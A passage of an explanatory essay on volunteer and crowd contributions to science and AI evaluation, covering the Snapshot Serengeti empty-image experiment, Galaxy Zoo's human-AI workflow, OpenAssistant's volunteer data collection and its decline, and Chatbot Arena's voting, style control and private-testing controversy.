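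Alex Bowyer, a web scientist at Zooniverse, ran the test in July 2015. His account is in MICO's *Blank and non-blank images in Snapshot Serengeti* (2015). Software drew up a set of 70 images for each user, of which 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent were empty. A control group saw the natural mixture, which was about 71 per cent empty. Over three weeks, 1,882 people took part in 4,204 sessions. Bowyer removed the sessions in which the software had served ordinary images instead, leaving 1,506.

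The more empty images people saw, the longer they stayed on average. If the share of empty images made no difference, variation this large between the groups would occur less than twice in 100,000 tries. In pairwise comparisons, people who saw no empty images left sooner than the group with 80 per cent empty images (p = 0.00006) and the control group (p = 0.0009). The group with 20 per cent also differed from the group with 80 per cent (p = 0.011), but not reliably from the control group (p = 0.107). Removing every empty image clearly shortened sessions, but it is unclear whether removing most of them did.

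Bowyer's explanation is intermittent reward, which psychologists since B. F. Skinner have studied in animals and gamblers. People keep going longer when a reward comes rarely and unpredictably than when it comes every time. On this view, a lion is exciting because the last six pictures showed only grass. One volunteer compared the work to panning for gold, and another never knew which animal would come next.

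The earlier account by MICO had also suggested that a task with too few empty pictures might feel more arduous. Empty pictures would then help by giving volunteers a rest, since an empty picture takes one click, while a herd requires the volunteer to name the species and count the animals. The experiment can't separate this effect from the appeal of finding rare animals, because adding empty pictures makes the animals rarer and the work lighter at the same time. The difference matters for applying the finding, because any quick task will do if people need rest, but if they are hunting for something, easy tasks help only when there is something worth finding.

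The analysis also has statistical weaknesses. Bowyer analysed sessions rather than people, and one person's sessions are likely to resemble each other, which makes the p-values too low. He discarded nearly two-thirds of the sessions. The share of empty pictures also varied a lot in short sessions, so someone in the 20 per cent group could easily see four empty pictures in the first five.

A bigger problem is that longer sessions don't necessarily produce more useful work. MICO concludes that projects should optimise for the volunteer's experience rather than for efficiency. Yet in the natural mixture, only about 29 of every 100 images contain an animal. If software could remove the empty ones perfectly, a volunteer could stop after 29 images instead of 100 and the project would be no worse off. Bowyer showed that people leave sooner with fewer empty images, but not that they leave this much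 sooner. MICO similarly warns that showing people images already known to be empty makes sense only if it gains more classifications than it wastes.

The natural mixture has about 2.4 empty pictures for each one with an animal, but this resembles the two-to-one Stack Exchange ratio only in size, because it compares tasks all done by the same people rather than types of people. The experiment did not find a best mixture, and Bowyer left open whether there is one.

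### When software takes the easy images

Citizen science projects went ahead with automation anyway. Snapshot Serengeti announced in *Machine learning and citizen science* (2019) that it would use AI to reduce the volunteer effort it needed. On Camera CATalogue, another wildlife project, each image used to need five volunteers. Under the new system, an image is finished if the first two volunteers agree with the AI model. Fortson and colleagues report that this cut human effort by 43 per cent with no loss of accuracy. *Help Me to Help You* (Wright, Fortson and colleagues, 2019) estimated that combining volunteers and AI more closely could save up to 87 per cent of the effort on one dataset and up to 92.8 per cent on another.

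Such figures depend on volunteers behaving the same way whatever they see, which the Serengeti experiment had put in doubt. *Citizen science frontiers*, a review of Zooniverse's experience, warns that such design choices can accidentally reduce volunteers' engagement. Ali Swanson, who founded Snapshot Serengeti, was less concerned. She told Pacific Standard, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Make Citizen Scientists Obsolete?*, that other projects had far more data than volunteers could handle. Volunteers may therefore not run out of work, but they may still enjoy it less.

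*A new Workflow for Human-AI Collaboration in Citizen Science* (Gal, Segal and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that directly measured the effect on volunteers at Galaxy Zoo, where people classify galaxies by shape. The trial followed 4,971 people for about four months in 2019. New users could choose the classic version, which showed images in sequence, or an enhanced version, in which an AI model classified the images first and those it classified with low confidence got priority for human attention. The researchers randomly divided the people who chose the enhanced version into five groups. Four groups saw different messages about working with the AI at the start of each session, and one saw none.

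| | Classifications per person | Sessions per person |
|---|---|---|
| Classic version | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| Enhanced, no message | 36.0 | 3.1 |
| Enhanced, "We need you to classify the hard ones!" | 46.4 | 4.1 |

People in the enhanced version spent longer on each image and came back more often. The groups did not differ reliably in the number of classifications per session or in their quality, which the researchers judged by agreement with the previous year's classifications. Volunteers therefore seemed to do more when they got harder work.

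Much of that difference probably comes from who chose which version, since people who choose a version called "enhanced" may be keener from the start. Gal and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing people who behaved similarly within a session. After the correction, the advantage of the enhanced version without a message was no longer statistically significant. The correction is flawed because the matched behaviours included time spent on each image, which the harder images could have changed. These results are not good evidence that hard images alone make people contribute more, but they also show no sign that hard images drive people away.

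The evidence for the message is stronger, because people were randomly assigned to see it. Those told that the computer was handling the easy galaxies and that help was needed with the hard ones made 29 per cent more classifications than people who saw no message. The researchers excluded the 456 people who opted out of receiving messages, which favours the messages because the least interested people in the group without messages had no similar way to drop out of the comparison. But even if those 456 people had been spread evenly over the four messages and had contributed nothing, the average for the successful message would still have been about 40 classifications, against 36 for the group without messages.

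Harder work did no visible harm on Galaxy Zoo, while a lack of empty pictures shortened sessions on Snapshot Serengeti. This may be because an easy galaxy is still a picture of a galaxy, so removing it doesn't make the search a chore, as removing all the empty pictures of grass might. It may also have helped that Galaxy Zoo's volunteers knew what the AI was for, whereas Bowyer's users saw a changed mixture of pictures without any reason to feel more needed. The studies also measured different things, since Galaxy Zoo's gain came from people returning and Bowyer looked at the length of single visits. Gal and colleagues excluded 84 exceptionally active users, so the trial doesn't show how harder work affects the small core of people who do much of the work in most volunteer communities.

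Projects can also use AI without taking all the easy items away from volunteers. Gravity Spy, which sorts signals from gravitational-wave detectors, gives simpler images to beginners and harder ones to experienced volunteers. Newcomers therefore still have easy work to start with, as they did on Stack Overflow before it lost its routine questions.

### From pictures and quizzes to AI answers

As of 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment in which paid and unpaid people rate the same AI-written answers under otherwise equal conditions. The case for using volunteers to rate AI therefore rests partly on evidence from tasks that differ from it in important ways.

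Quizz's filter worked because people could find out that they were wrong. In many preference comparisons nobody knows the right choice, and even when somebody does, the rater seldom hears it. A volunteer who always prefers the more confident of two medical answers gets no discouragement, may enjoy the task, and would stay. A doctor who sees how hard the choice is might give up, as the doubtful workers did on Planet Hunters. An operator could mix in comparisons with known answers and show people how they did. This is feasible for arithmetic or medical facts, but for tone or taste it would only train people to agree with the operator.

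Easy items also differ between the two tasks. A volunteer can see at a glance that a photograph is empty, but a rater has to read at least part of two answers to discover that a comparison is easy, so it may provide little rest. If volunteers instead keep going because they hope to see a lion, it isn't clear what raters would hope to find. For some it might be a clever or funny answer, which is as likely to turn up in an easy comparison as in a hard one. Adding easy comparisons to a rater's queue could therefore fail under either explanation of the Serengeti result.

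The warning about piece rates probably applies better to AI feedback. Every light curve had 1,600 data points, so workers knew roughly how much they had to examine for three cents. AI answers range from a sentence to many pages of code. With a flat price per comparison, careful reading lowers a worker's hourly pay most when the answers are longest, and skimming is hard to detect without known answers to check against, such as the planets planted in the light curves.

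## OpenAssistant: volunteers who wrote and ranked assistant conversations

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, a group of AI enthusiasts started OpenAssistant, a project to build an open alternative without paying anyone to write or rate its training data. They worked through LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets for AI. Yannic Kilcher, one of the founders, had a popular YouTube channel about machine learning. On 5 February, Kilcher, Köpf and colleagues (2023) appealed to the public for data in *We Need Your Help!*. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that by mid-April more than 13,500 volunteers had completed over 625,000 tasks and produced conversations containing 161,443 messages in 35 languages.

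OpenAssistant was probably the largest attempt to produce training data for AI assistants by letting anyone volunteer. Volunteers could do the harder work of writing answers or the easier work of judging them, both on the same website.

### How a conversation grew

Each conversation grew as a tree, in five steps:

1. A volunteer wrote an opening prompt, such as "Why can't we divide by 0?"
2. Other volunteers labelled the prompt. They marked spam and breaches of the guidelines, and could rate qualities such as creativity and politeness on five-point scales.
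3. Volunteers wrote replies in the role of the assistant. Others continued the conversation in the role of the person asking.
4. Volunteers labelled the replies in the same way as the prompts.
5. Volunteers ranked the competing assistant replies to the same message from best to worst.

A prompt could have several replies, and each reply could have its own follow-up, so the conversation branched. The website saved each step separately, so no work was lost when a volunteer did one task and left. This is the modularity that Benkler thought peer production needs. But a follow-up question could come from someone who hadn't taken part in the conversation, and the volunteers didn't have real problems they needed answers to, as people who ask questions on Stack Overflow do.

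The guidelines told volunteers who wrote as the assistant to check facts against credible sources, warn people about dangerous activities and give at least two viewpoints when asked for an opinion. Kilcher and colleagues call writing as the assistant the more labour-intensive task, but say many users enjoyed it most because the topics were so varied.

### Who got which task

Volunteers could choose a type of task or let the software pick one at random, weighted towards what the project needed. So many people wanted to write prompts that the organisers introduced a lottery, in which new prompts went into a pool and the software opened only some of them for replies. Under the settings Kilcher and colleagues published, at most 100 conversation trees could be active at once, and the site stopped asking for prompts in a language when more than 1,000 were waiting.

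When assigning reply tasks, OpenAssistant's software prioritised messages with fewer than two replies. Type A users in the Stack Exchange growth model choose such posts themselves, but OpenAssistant's organisers controlled this priority through a setting they could change quickly.

People could also skip a task. If more than 25 of them skipped replying to the same message, the software halted the whole tree. That is an easy way to get rid of nonsense, but more than 25 people might also skip a specialised question before it reached anyone able to answer it. By November 2023, 3,089 trees had been halted, though that figure doesn't separate trees halted by the software from those halted by human moderators.

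### Merging the rankings and removing spam

Several people ranked each set of replies, and the project combined their rankings with ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. For example, suppose nine people rank three replies. Four choose the order A, B, C, three choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. In pairwise comparisons, B beats C by 7 to 2, A beats B by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. These results form a cycle. The method accepts results in order from the widest margin to the narrowest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. Here it accepts B over C and A over B, skips C over A, and produces the order A, B, C.

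The published settings made this mostly unnecessary. They allowed two replies per message and required three rankings, so the method amounts to a majority vote among three people. If each person has a 70 per cent chance of picking the better reply, and they judge independently, the majority picks it 78 per cent of the time. Merging rankings therefore helps on easy cases, but it can hurt on hard ones. If a plausible mistake fools most people and each has only a 40 per cent chance of picking the better reply, the majority picks it 35 per cent of the time.

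Labelling was the first defence against spam. Three volunteers reviewed each message, and the acceptance threshold was 0.6, so presumably two of the three had to approve. The software also deleted any reply with more than four red flags. A private "Trollboard" showed moderators which users had the most negative labels, reports and downvotes. In the final data, described in OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, reviewers or moderators had rejected 19,296 of 208,584 messages, about 9 per cent. Many of the deletions were only for a wrong language tag.

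Text pasted from ChatGPT was harder to catch because it was polite and well formatted, so three hurried reviewers might well approve it. The organisers banned people who submitted it and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", but Kilcher and colleagues admit that some of it probably remained.

### The mix of routine and difficult tasks

The announcement of the first release, Kilcher (2023), in *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!*, advertised over 600,000 human-generated data points. Most of these must have been judgements, since the dataset had only 161,443 messages. Kilcher and colleagues don't list the tasks by type, but subtraction gives a reasonable estimate:

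| Task | Estimated number | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing opening prompts | 66,497 | One per tree |
| Writing follow-ups as the asker | 25,332 | 91,829 prompts of both kinds, minus 66,497 |
| Writing replies as the assistant | 61,038 | 69,614 replies, minus 8,576 written by machines |
| Labelling and ranking | 472,133 | 625,000 tasks, minus the three rows above |

The third row assumes that all the machine-written messages were assistant replies. If labelling and ranking count as routine and writing a reply counts as difficult, volunteers did about 7.7 routine tasks for each difficult one. The ratio rises to 9.2 if writing prompts and follow-ups also counts as routine, and falls to 3.1 if it counts as difficult.

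All three figures are above two to one, but they describe a mix of tasks rather than a mix of people, as the Stack Exchange ratio does. One volunteer might have labelled eight messages and then written a reply. The published files give a code for the writer of each message but only an average and a count for the labels, so they can't show who did the labelling, how common it was to do both tasks, or whether some people specialised in labelling.

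The organisers' settings largely determined the mix of tasks, so it doesn't show what volunteers preferred either. The settings aimed for trees of nine messages, such as an opening prompt, two replies, a follow-up to each reply, and two replies to each follow-up. Six of these messages are assistant replies. Reviewing every message three times takes 27 labelling tasks, and ranking each of the three pairs of replies three times takes another 9. That makes 36 routine tasks to the 6 difficult ones of writing assistant replies, or six to one. With two reviews per message, the ratio would be 4.5 to one. The settings changed during the project, so this is only a rough guide, but it is fairly close to the estimate of 7.7.

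The checking may also not have been routine. Under the guidelines, labellers had to research whether a reply was accurate and skip it if they couldn't tell. This was difficult for an answer about quantum physics, one of the topics in the data, although labellers who ignored the instruction would have had a routine task and may have done it badly.

### What was in short supply

Volunteers wrote far more prompts than they could answer. In April, 52,159 of the 66,497 trees, or 78 per cent, were just an opening prompt with no reply. In November, 44,550 prompts were still waiting in the lottery, while volunteers had finished 13,854 trees. Most of the waiting prompts had already passed review. At three reviews per prompt, volunteers would have completed over 130,000 labelling tasks on prompts that never got a reply.

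In November, only 20 trees were waiting for rankings, so rankings were not the main source of delay, at least by the end. Another 3,102 trees were still growing and needed replies, follow-ups or labels. Assistant replies were probably the scarcest contribution, because they took the longest and everything after them had to wait. The organisers seem to have agreed, since they offered extra points for them. But 4,319 opening prompts were waiting for review, so some stages were also short of labellers.

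This shortage differs from the one in the argument for the two-to-one ratio. On Stack Exchange, an unanswered question disappoints someone who may not come back. On OpenAssistant, a prompt was usually an invented exercise, so leaving it unanswered mainly wasted some labelling. Good answers also didn't bring in new people. Kilcher and colleagues link the surges of contributors to YouTube videos about the project.

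### Points, power users and the survey

OpenAssistant's points system, unlike Stack Overflow's, took some account of difficulty by awarding more for writing a reply than for writing a prompt. The site held back a large part of the points until other volunteers had judged the work. A reply gained points if they ranked it highly and lost points if they marked it as spam. Daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards showed the totals.

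Kilcher and colleagues mention no such bonus for accurate labelling or ranking, so someone who read both replies carefully may have earned no more than someone who glanced at them. The Planet Hunters workers who were paid a flat rate per light curve were in a similar position.

The average volunteer completed about 46 tasks, but a small number of power users supplied a significant proportion of the messages. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the data over-represents these users' values and interests. A reward model trained on it would learn mostly from the most active volunteers, who may not be typical of all 13,500 volunteers, let alone of people who use chatbots.

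The organisers also surveyed the volunteers through an announcement on Discord, the chat service where the project's community met. Of the first 226 people to respond, 201 were men and 10 were women, and the median age was 26. A later version of the results has 270 respondents:

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm glad I contributed | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| The tasks were enjoyable and engaging | 62% | 28% | 10% |
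| The tasks were repetitive | 41% | 37% | 21% |

For 111 of the 270 respondents, this was their first community project, so the appeal reached well beyond experienced open-source contributors. But the respondents were only about 2 per cent of the volunteers, and they still read the project's announcements, so the survey probably missed people who had got bored and left. Respondents who were glad to have helped may also not have wanted to do any more, and four in ten found the work repetitive even in this friendly sample.

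### Why collection ended

Contributions fell steeply after the first release. OpenAssistant ended its first dataset on 12 April, 86 days after the oldest message, and its second on 5 November. Both include unfinished trees, so the totals are comparable:

| | Messages per day | Excluding opening prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January to 12 April 2023 | 1,877 | 1,104 |
| 12 April to 5 November 2023 | 228 | 208 |

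The second column is the fairer comparison, because the software was rationing prompts. It still shows a fall of 81 per cent. (A few of the messages were machine-written, but too few in the first period to change the picture.)

Kilcher announced the end of the project in a video on 24 October. According to the programmer Simon Willison's blog summary, *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the team declared victory because other developers had used the data, but admitted that it could no longer justify the overhead of the infrastructure and the moderation teams. In an interview for SuperDataScience's *SDS 733* (2023), published that November, Kilcher said that interest had waned and people had moved on. He described the early months as a special time whose momentum the team had tried to use.

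A third account comes from the project's GitHub page, where its programmers shared their code. In *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, a user called JuliaBonita blamed poor leadership and bad communication. One contributor replied that funding was hard to find and that they were all basically volunteers with jobs. Another reply, apparently from the core team, said that the founders all had other obligations and cited a "lack of qualified volunteers who wanted to contribute or continue managing the project".

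These explanations are compatible. Moderators and servers cost nearly as much for 200 messages a day as for 2,000, so each message became more expensive as volunteers left. OpenAssistant therefore met Benkler's condition of easy integration only while contributions were plentiful. The team's reply on GitHub also suggests that the project ended up short of people to run it. The division between people who answer routine questions and people who answer difficult ones leaves out that role.

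Volunteers who had joined to break a monopoly also had less reason to label messages. Kilcher recalled in the interview that nothing open resembled ChatGPT when they began. By the time he spoke, Meta had released its Llama 2 models, and he thought anyone could easily train an assistant.

The organisers had expected people to leave. One of LAION's principles for the project was to get a first version out fast "while we still have momentum". Kilcher and colleagues say they divided the work into single steps so that less would be lost when users dropped out, and they hoped variety would keep people active. They also suggested that the points system might one day give veterans preferential access to more engaging tasks. That might have helped with the replies, which many already enjoyed, but would have left the duller labelling to newcomers.

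The claim of victory has some support. In 5,889 comparisons, excluding ties, people preferred a 12-billion-parameter model trained on the volunteers' data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 48.3 per cent of the time. The comparisons came from only 348 submissions, so the stated margin of error of 1.3 points is probably too narrow. The result is impressive for three months of unpaid work, but it is mainly evidence of the quality of the volunteers' writing, because the team had not yet finished using their rankings for reinforcement learning.

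### Recruiting by language

OpenAssistant recruited whoever heard about it, and the languages in its data reflect this. English and Spanish account for 64 per cent of the messages collected by November. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the amount of Spanish to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning.

Languages with few volunteers finished few trees, since each tree needed people to write replies and others to review and rank them. Nearly all of a small group's work could therefore go to waste. About 76 per cent of the English messages belonged to finished trees, compared with only 24 of 1,635 messages in Korean and one of 763 in Swedish.

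In Aya, a project by the research arm of the AI company Cohere, volunteer ambassadors instead recruited speakers of their own languages and organised the work. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports about 204,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages, from roughly 3,000 people in 119 countries. That is about 68 pairs per person, compared with 11 messages per person at OpenAssistant. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Aya's total includes improved versions of existing pairs and OpenAssistant's volunteers also did about 35 labelling and ranking tasks each. Each Aya pair could also be used on its own, so a small community could produce something useful without completing a whole conversation tree. But as at OpenAssistant, a few people did much of the work.

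*Project PIAF* (Keraron, Lancrenon and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier French project that held live sessions where volunteers wrote questions about Wikipedia articles alongside the staff. Most came out of curiosity about AI, and the staff explained how it worked. Newcomers to the project's website took a short test on the guidelines before they could contribute, and volunteers chose the subjects they worked on. The project put quality before quantity, and its first release covered only 191 articles.

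OpenAssistant ran out of organisers, and staffed sessions and ambassadors both add them. Arena, which was still collecting votes in 2026, needs fewer organisers because its visitors supply only prompts and preferences, which OpenAssistant had no trouble getting.

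## Chatbot Arena: anonymous votes in exchange for free use

Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare answers from two unnamed models. They can continue the conversation before voting, and they can reject both answers if neither is good. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, the platform rather than the visitor chooses the two models. The votes feed a public ranking that AI companies quote when they launch new models.

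OpenAssistant depended on people who wanted an open rival to ChatGPT. Arena has collected far more judgements from visitors who need no motive beyond getting an answer.

### From a Berkeley project to a company

LMSYS, a research group from the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities, began collecting votes in April 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. LMSYS later gave the project its own website, partly to make it more independent (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The project became a company, LMArena, in April 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

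The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena has sold AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with its visitors since September 2025, and that by June 2026 these sales brought in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. The chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says Arena competes "for the same dollar" as the companies that supply paid raters. His *$100M in eight months* reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors that June. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

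### How votes become a ranking

Arena uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as reward models, but gives each AI model one score for all its answers. The scores are on the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Ignoring ties, a 100-point lead means a 64 per cent chance of winning a vote.

Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others. Chiang and colleagues favoured the pairs whose results were least certain. In a simulation, this reduced the number of votes needed to estimate win rates with a given precision from 6,800 to 4,400, but the number needed for overall scores fell by only about 5 per cent. To stop common pairs from dominating the ranking, they weighted each vote in inverse proportion to the pair's chance of appearing, so a vote on a pair four times as likely to appear counted a quarter as much. Arena still weights votes this way, which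 corrects for the uneven choice of pairs but not for who votes or what they ask.

### What a visitor gets for a vote

Chiang and colleagues let people use more than 50 models for free and ask whatever they liked, expecting this to be reason enough to visit. Curiosity also encourages voting, because visitors have to vote to find out which models wrote the answers. Votes rose sharply whenever the site added a new model or the ranking changed. Neither free use nor learning the models' names depends on other visitors, so the site needs no community, reputation points or sense of duty.

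Chatbot Arena also doesn't need people to come back. In the early data, the average visitor cast 2.7 votes, while the average OpenAssistant volunteer did about 46 tasks. Chiang and colleagues list an Anthropic dataset in which 143 people account for 338,704 conversations, an average of almost 2,400 each. Arena's ranking is therefore less likely to reflect the tastes of a few raters, although some people may have voted far more often than the average.

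The drawback is that visitors can take the answers and leave without voting. Chatbot Arena has about one vote for every nine conversations. Some of the others took place in parts of the site without voting, such as the one where visitors chat with a single model of their choice.

Voting may even have slowed as the site grew. LMArena reported 50 million votes between May 2025 and early January 2026, or 6 to 7 million a month. It had collected about 3 million before that, so the June total implies roughly 5 million a month in the first half of 2026. Over the same half-year, Arena's reported monthly users rose from 5 million to 10 million. These are round numbers from company announcements, and the company may have changed how it counts. But a fall in votes per user would make sense if more people now use Arena as an ordinary free chatbot.

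Yupp, a rival site, paid its users to compare answers. It attracted 1.3 million people and closed in March 2026, nine months after its launch. Failory, a newsletter about start-ups, blames AI companies' growing preference for specialists and says comparing answers became tedious once the novelty wore off. Paying users was not enough to keep Yupp open, though one start-up's failure doesn't prove that paying them was a mistake.

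### Easy and hard prompts

The argument for balancing routine and difficult questions on Stack Exchange was that somebody has to answer them. On Arena, the models answer everything within seconds or minutes, so hard questions don't pile up and newcomers don't leave because nobody replied. The mix of tasks depends on what visitors choose to ask.

According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, software accounts for about 28 per cent of prompts, writing and language for 25 per cent, and the sciences for 17 per cent. LMArena classifies a prompt as hard if it meets at least six of seven criteria, such as being complex, calling for creativity or requiring knowledge of a particular field. About a third of prompts qualify.

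That matches the Stack Exchange ratio, but only because of where LMArena set the threshold for hard prompts. The threshold is fairly low, and LMArena's own examples include how to get rid of algae in a fish tank and how to work out two dates in Python. Its stricter label, expert, covers 5.5 per cent of prompts, which makes the ratio 17 to 1. Both labels apply to 3.8 per cent of prompts. Both ratios count prompts rather than people.

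An AI model assigns the expert label by reading the prompt alone, and nobody checks who wrote it. One example is a request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it is used to prove that Nash equilibria exist. A student seems at least as likely to ask this as a mathematician, and a student who needs the explanation would struggle to spot a mistake in it. Asking a hard question takes a few seconds, but judging the answers properly could take an hour. Arena counts careful and hasty votes equally, just as Stack Overflow's points system treats easy and hard answers the same.

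Because Arena cannot send hard prompts to better raters, it sorts the votes afterwards. It calculates separate rankings from the votes on hard prompts and on expert ones, and these separate the models more clearly. LMArena compared the three rankings using equal numbers of votes:

| Votes used | Gap between 1st and 30th model | Chance that the 1st beats the 30th |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 56 points | 58% |
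| Hard prompts | 66 points | 59% |
| Expert prompts | 84 points | 62% |

The last column, calculated from the gaps in points, shows a modest overall improvement, though it can be large for particular models. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which used votes up to December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 nearly tied on general prompts, scoring 1460 and 1465. On expert prompts they scored 1545 and 1440, so voters would choose Claude about 65 per cent of the time.

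Chiang and colleagues had found an early sign of this when they had another AI model judge GPT-4 against the weaker Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97 per cent of the time on programming games in Python but only 53 per cent on film recommendations, where either model was good enough. Routine prompts bring people to the site but do little to help rank the best models. Arena has to collect about 18 votes to get one for the expert ranking.

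### Whether voters can tell which answer is better

The main evidence on the votes' accuracy is a small check by Chiang and colleagues. They randomly sampled comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Berkeley graduate students judged the same answers without seeing the models' names, using a search engine to check facts and spending three to five minutes on each. Visitors agreed with these experts 73 to 83 per cent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79 to 90 per cent of the time. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

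That conclusion is too generous. GPT-4 Turbo won most of these battles whoever was judging, so even two people who voted without looking at the particular answers would often have agreed. The last column below estimates how often, from the share of wins that each judge gave GPT-4 Turbo:

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Judges | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Visitors and expert 1 | 73% | 75% |
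| Llama 2 13B | Visitors and expert 2 | 78% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Visitors and expert 1 | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Visitors and expert 2 | 83% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two experts | 79% | 76% |

The estimates are rough because they ignore ties, but in one of the four comparisons visitors agreed with an expert no more often than chance would predict, and in another only slightly more often. The experts also agreed with each other little more often than chance on the GPT-3.5 Turbo battles, which suggests that for many of the prompts neither answer was clearly better. Where visitors did worse than the experts, Chiang and colleagues mostly blamed mistakes and missed factual errors.

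A ranking can stay the same despite many bad votes. Visitors judged GPT-4 Turbo the winner in 81 per cent of its battles against Llama, and the experts did so in 87 and 89 per cent, so all of them ranked it above Llama. Random mistakes shrink the gap between two models without reversing it. Biased mistakes are more dangerous because the top 30 models are so close together that even a small bias could reorder them. People can also manipulate anonymous votes, which Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* forbids.

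Votes on expert prompts seem to track professional quality to some extent, even though many of the voters may not be professionals. Five models appear both in Arena's expert ranking and in GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts judge models' work on professional tasks. The two rankings agree on the order of nine of the ten possible pairs if OpenAI tested the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons at length before answering, and on seven if it tested the ordinary version. LMArena doesn't know which version OpenAI tested.

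### Length, tone and answers made to please

One way for mistakes to lean is towards answers that look good. Arena treats this as a real problem and corrects for it with "style control". It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each feature of style, such as length. With length alone, A's lead becomes

sA − sB + b × (length of A − length of B)

Here sA and sB are the two models' scores, which Arena estimates from the votes together with b. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, b is positive, and the adjustment lowers the score of a model that wins because its answers are long. Arena's researchers later adjusted for emotional tone in the same way, after noticing that newer models on Arena seemed more expressive than older ones.

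Style control can overcorrect. If an answer is longer because it covers an exception that the other answer missed, it loses some credit for covering it. Style control also changes only the ranking, so a reward model trained on the original votes still learns the voters' preferences about length and tone unless its developer makes a similar correction.

Developers have tuned models to voters' tastes. In April 2025 Meta had an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on the site. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference", and they tightened their rules as a result (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

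### Private tests and unequal data

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that the problem went well beyond one model. Some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper, as quoted in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), also found that the site showed closed models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them.

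How often a model appears affects both the precision of its score and how much data its developer receives. Under rules published by LMSYS (2024), developers could receive the conversations that included their own models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that such data could improve a model's results by up to 112 per cent on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena's prompts.

Private testing helps a company partly through luck. Suppose it enters 27 equally good versions and each gets 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Chance gives each score a standard error of about 11 points, so the luckiest version will typically score about 22 points too high, when the top 30 models span only about 60 points. Testing also helps because the company can use its 27 attempts to find out what voters like.

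Arena's *FAQ* defends private testing by arguing that companies try out many versions privately anyway, and that Arena gives the public a part in the choice. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allow every developer to test several versions. If a model was tested privately before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Because these votes are cast after the company has chosen a version, they remove the advantage of picking one that scored well by luck, but a company can still learn what pleases voters and build it into the model.

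The operators also became more open after the paper. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to publish a list of retired models from June 2025 and, from July, every vote behind the public ranking, so that outsiders could reproduce it. These changes make unequal treatment easier to detect, but they don't make access equal. A company with dozens of candidate models gains more from private tests than a university group with one, and Arena still gives developers conversations from those tests to help them improve their models.

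The site's rules guarantee that at least 20 per cent of battles will be between publicly available models, so up to 80 per cent may include an unreleased model that is being tested privately.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* concludes that rankings like Arena's measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. That warning is fair for the overall ranking but probably too strong for the expert ranking, because the expert ranking roughly agrees with GDPval.

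### Is it peer production?

Arena meets Benkler's three conditions for peer production better than OpenAssistant did. Each vote is independent of the others and takes one click once the visitor has read the answers, and a calculation combines the votes without a moderator. Visitors choose what to ask and when to stop. Judged only by how it organises the work, Arena is close to an ideal case of peer production.

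LMArena, however, shares only part of what the votes produce. Anyone can read the ranking and inspect the code behind it. But LMArena counted 50 million votes between May 2025 and January 2026, and reported releasing data on just 145,000 battles, or about one for every 345 votes. The 2025 promise to publish all the ranking votes covered the models' names and the results, but not all the prompts and answers, which are more useful for training. The April 2026 rules mention only "a fraction of the data".

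Under Arena's terms, visitors own what they type and the answers they get, but they give the company a permanent and irrevocable licence to use both and earn money from them. Visitors may not use the answers commercially. Arena also decides which models appear, how often, and who receives the conversations. At the voting pace of early 2026, its revenue came to very roughly $1.70 per vote.

Arena is closer to barter, because visitors exchange votes for answers. It is not commons-based peer production, because the contributors don't end up with a good that they can all freely use. Benkler's example of Google is similar, because the company treated other people's links as votes and built a private ranking from this by-product. The early Arena was nearer to a commons, because Chiang and colleagues committed to making the code and data available, and visitors had to agree to the public release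 of their conversations.

Some visitors may believe they are still contributing to that earlier project. The Next Web reports Angelopoulos saying that many people don't realise the business makes money and "still see us as like an open-source project". He also tells visitors they are "guiding AI towards your values" and compares voting on Arena to democracy. The comparison is weak, since anyone can vote as often as they like and Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers.

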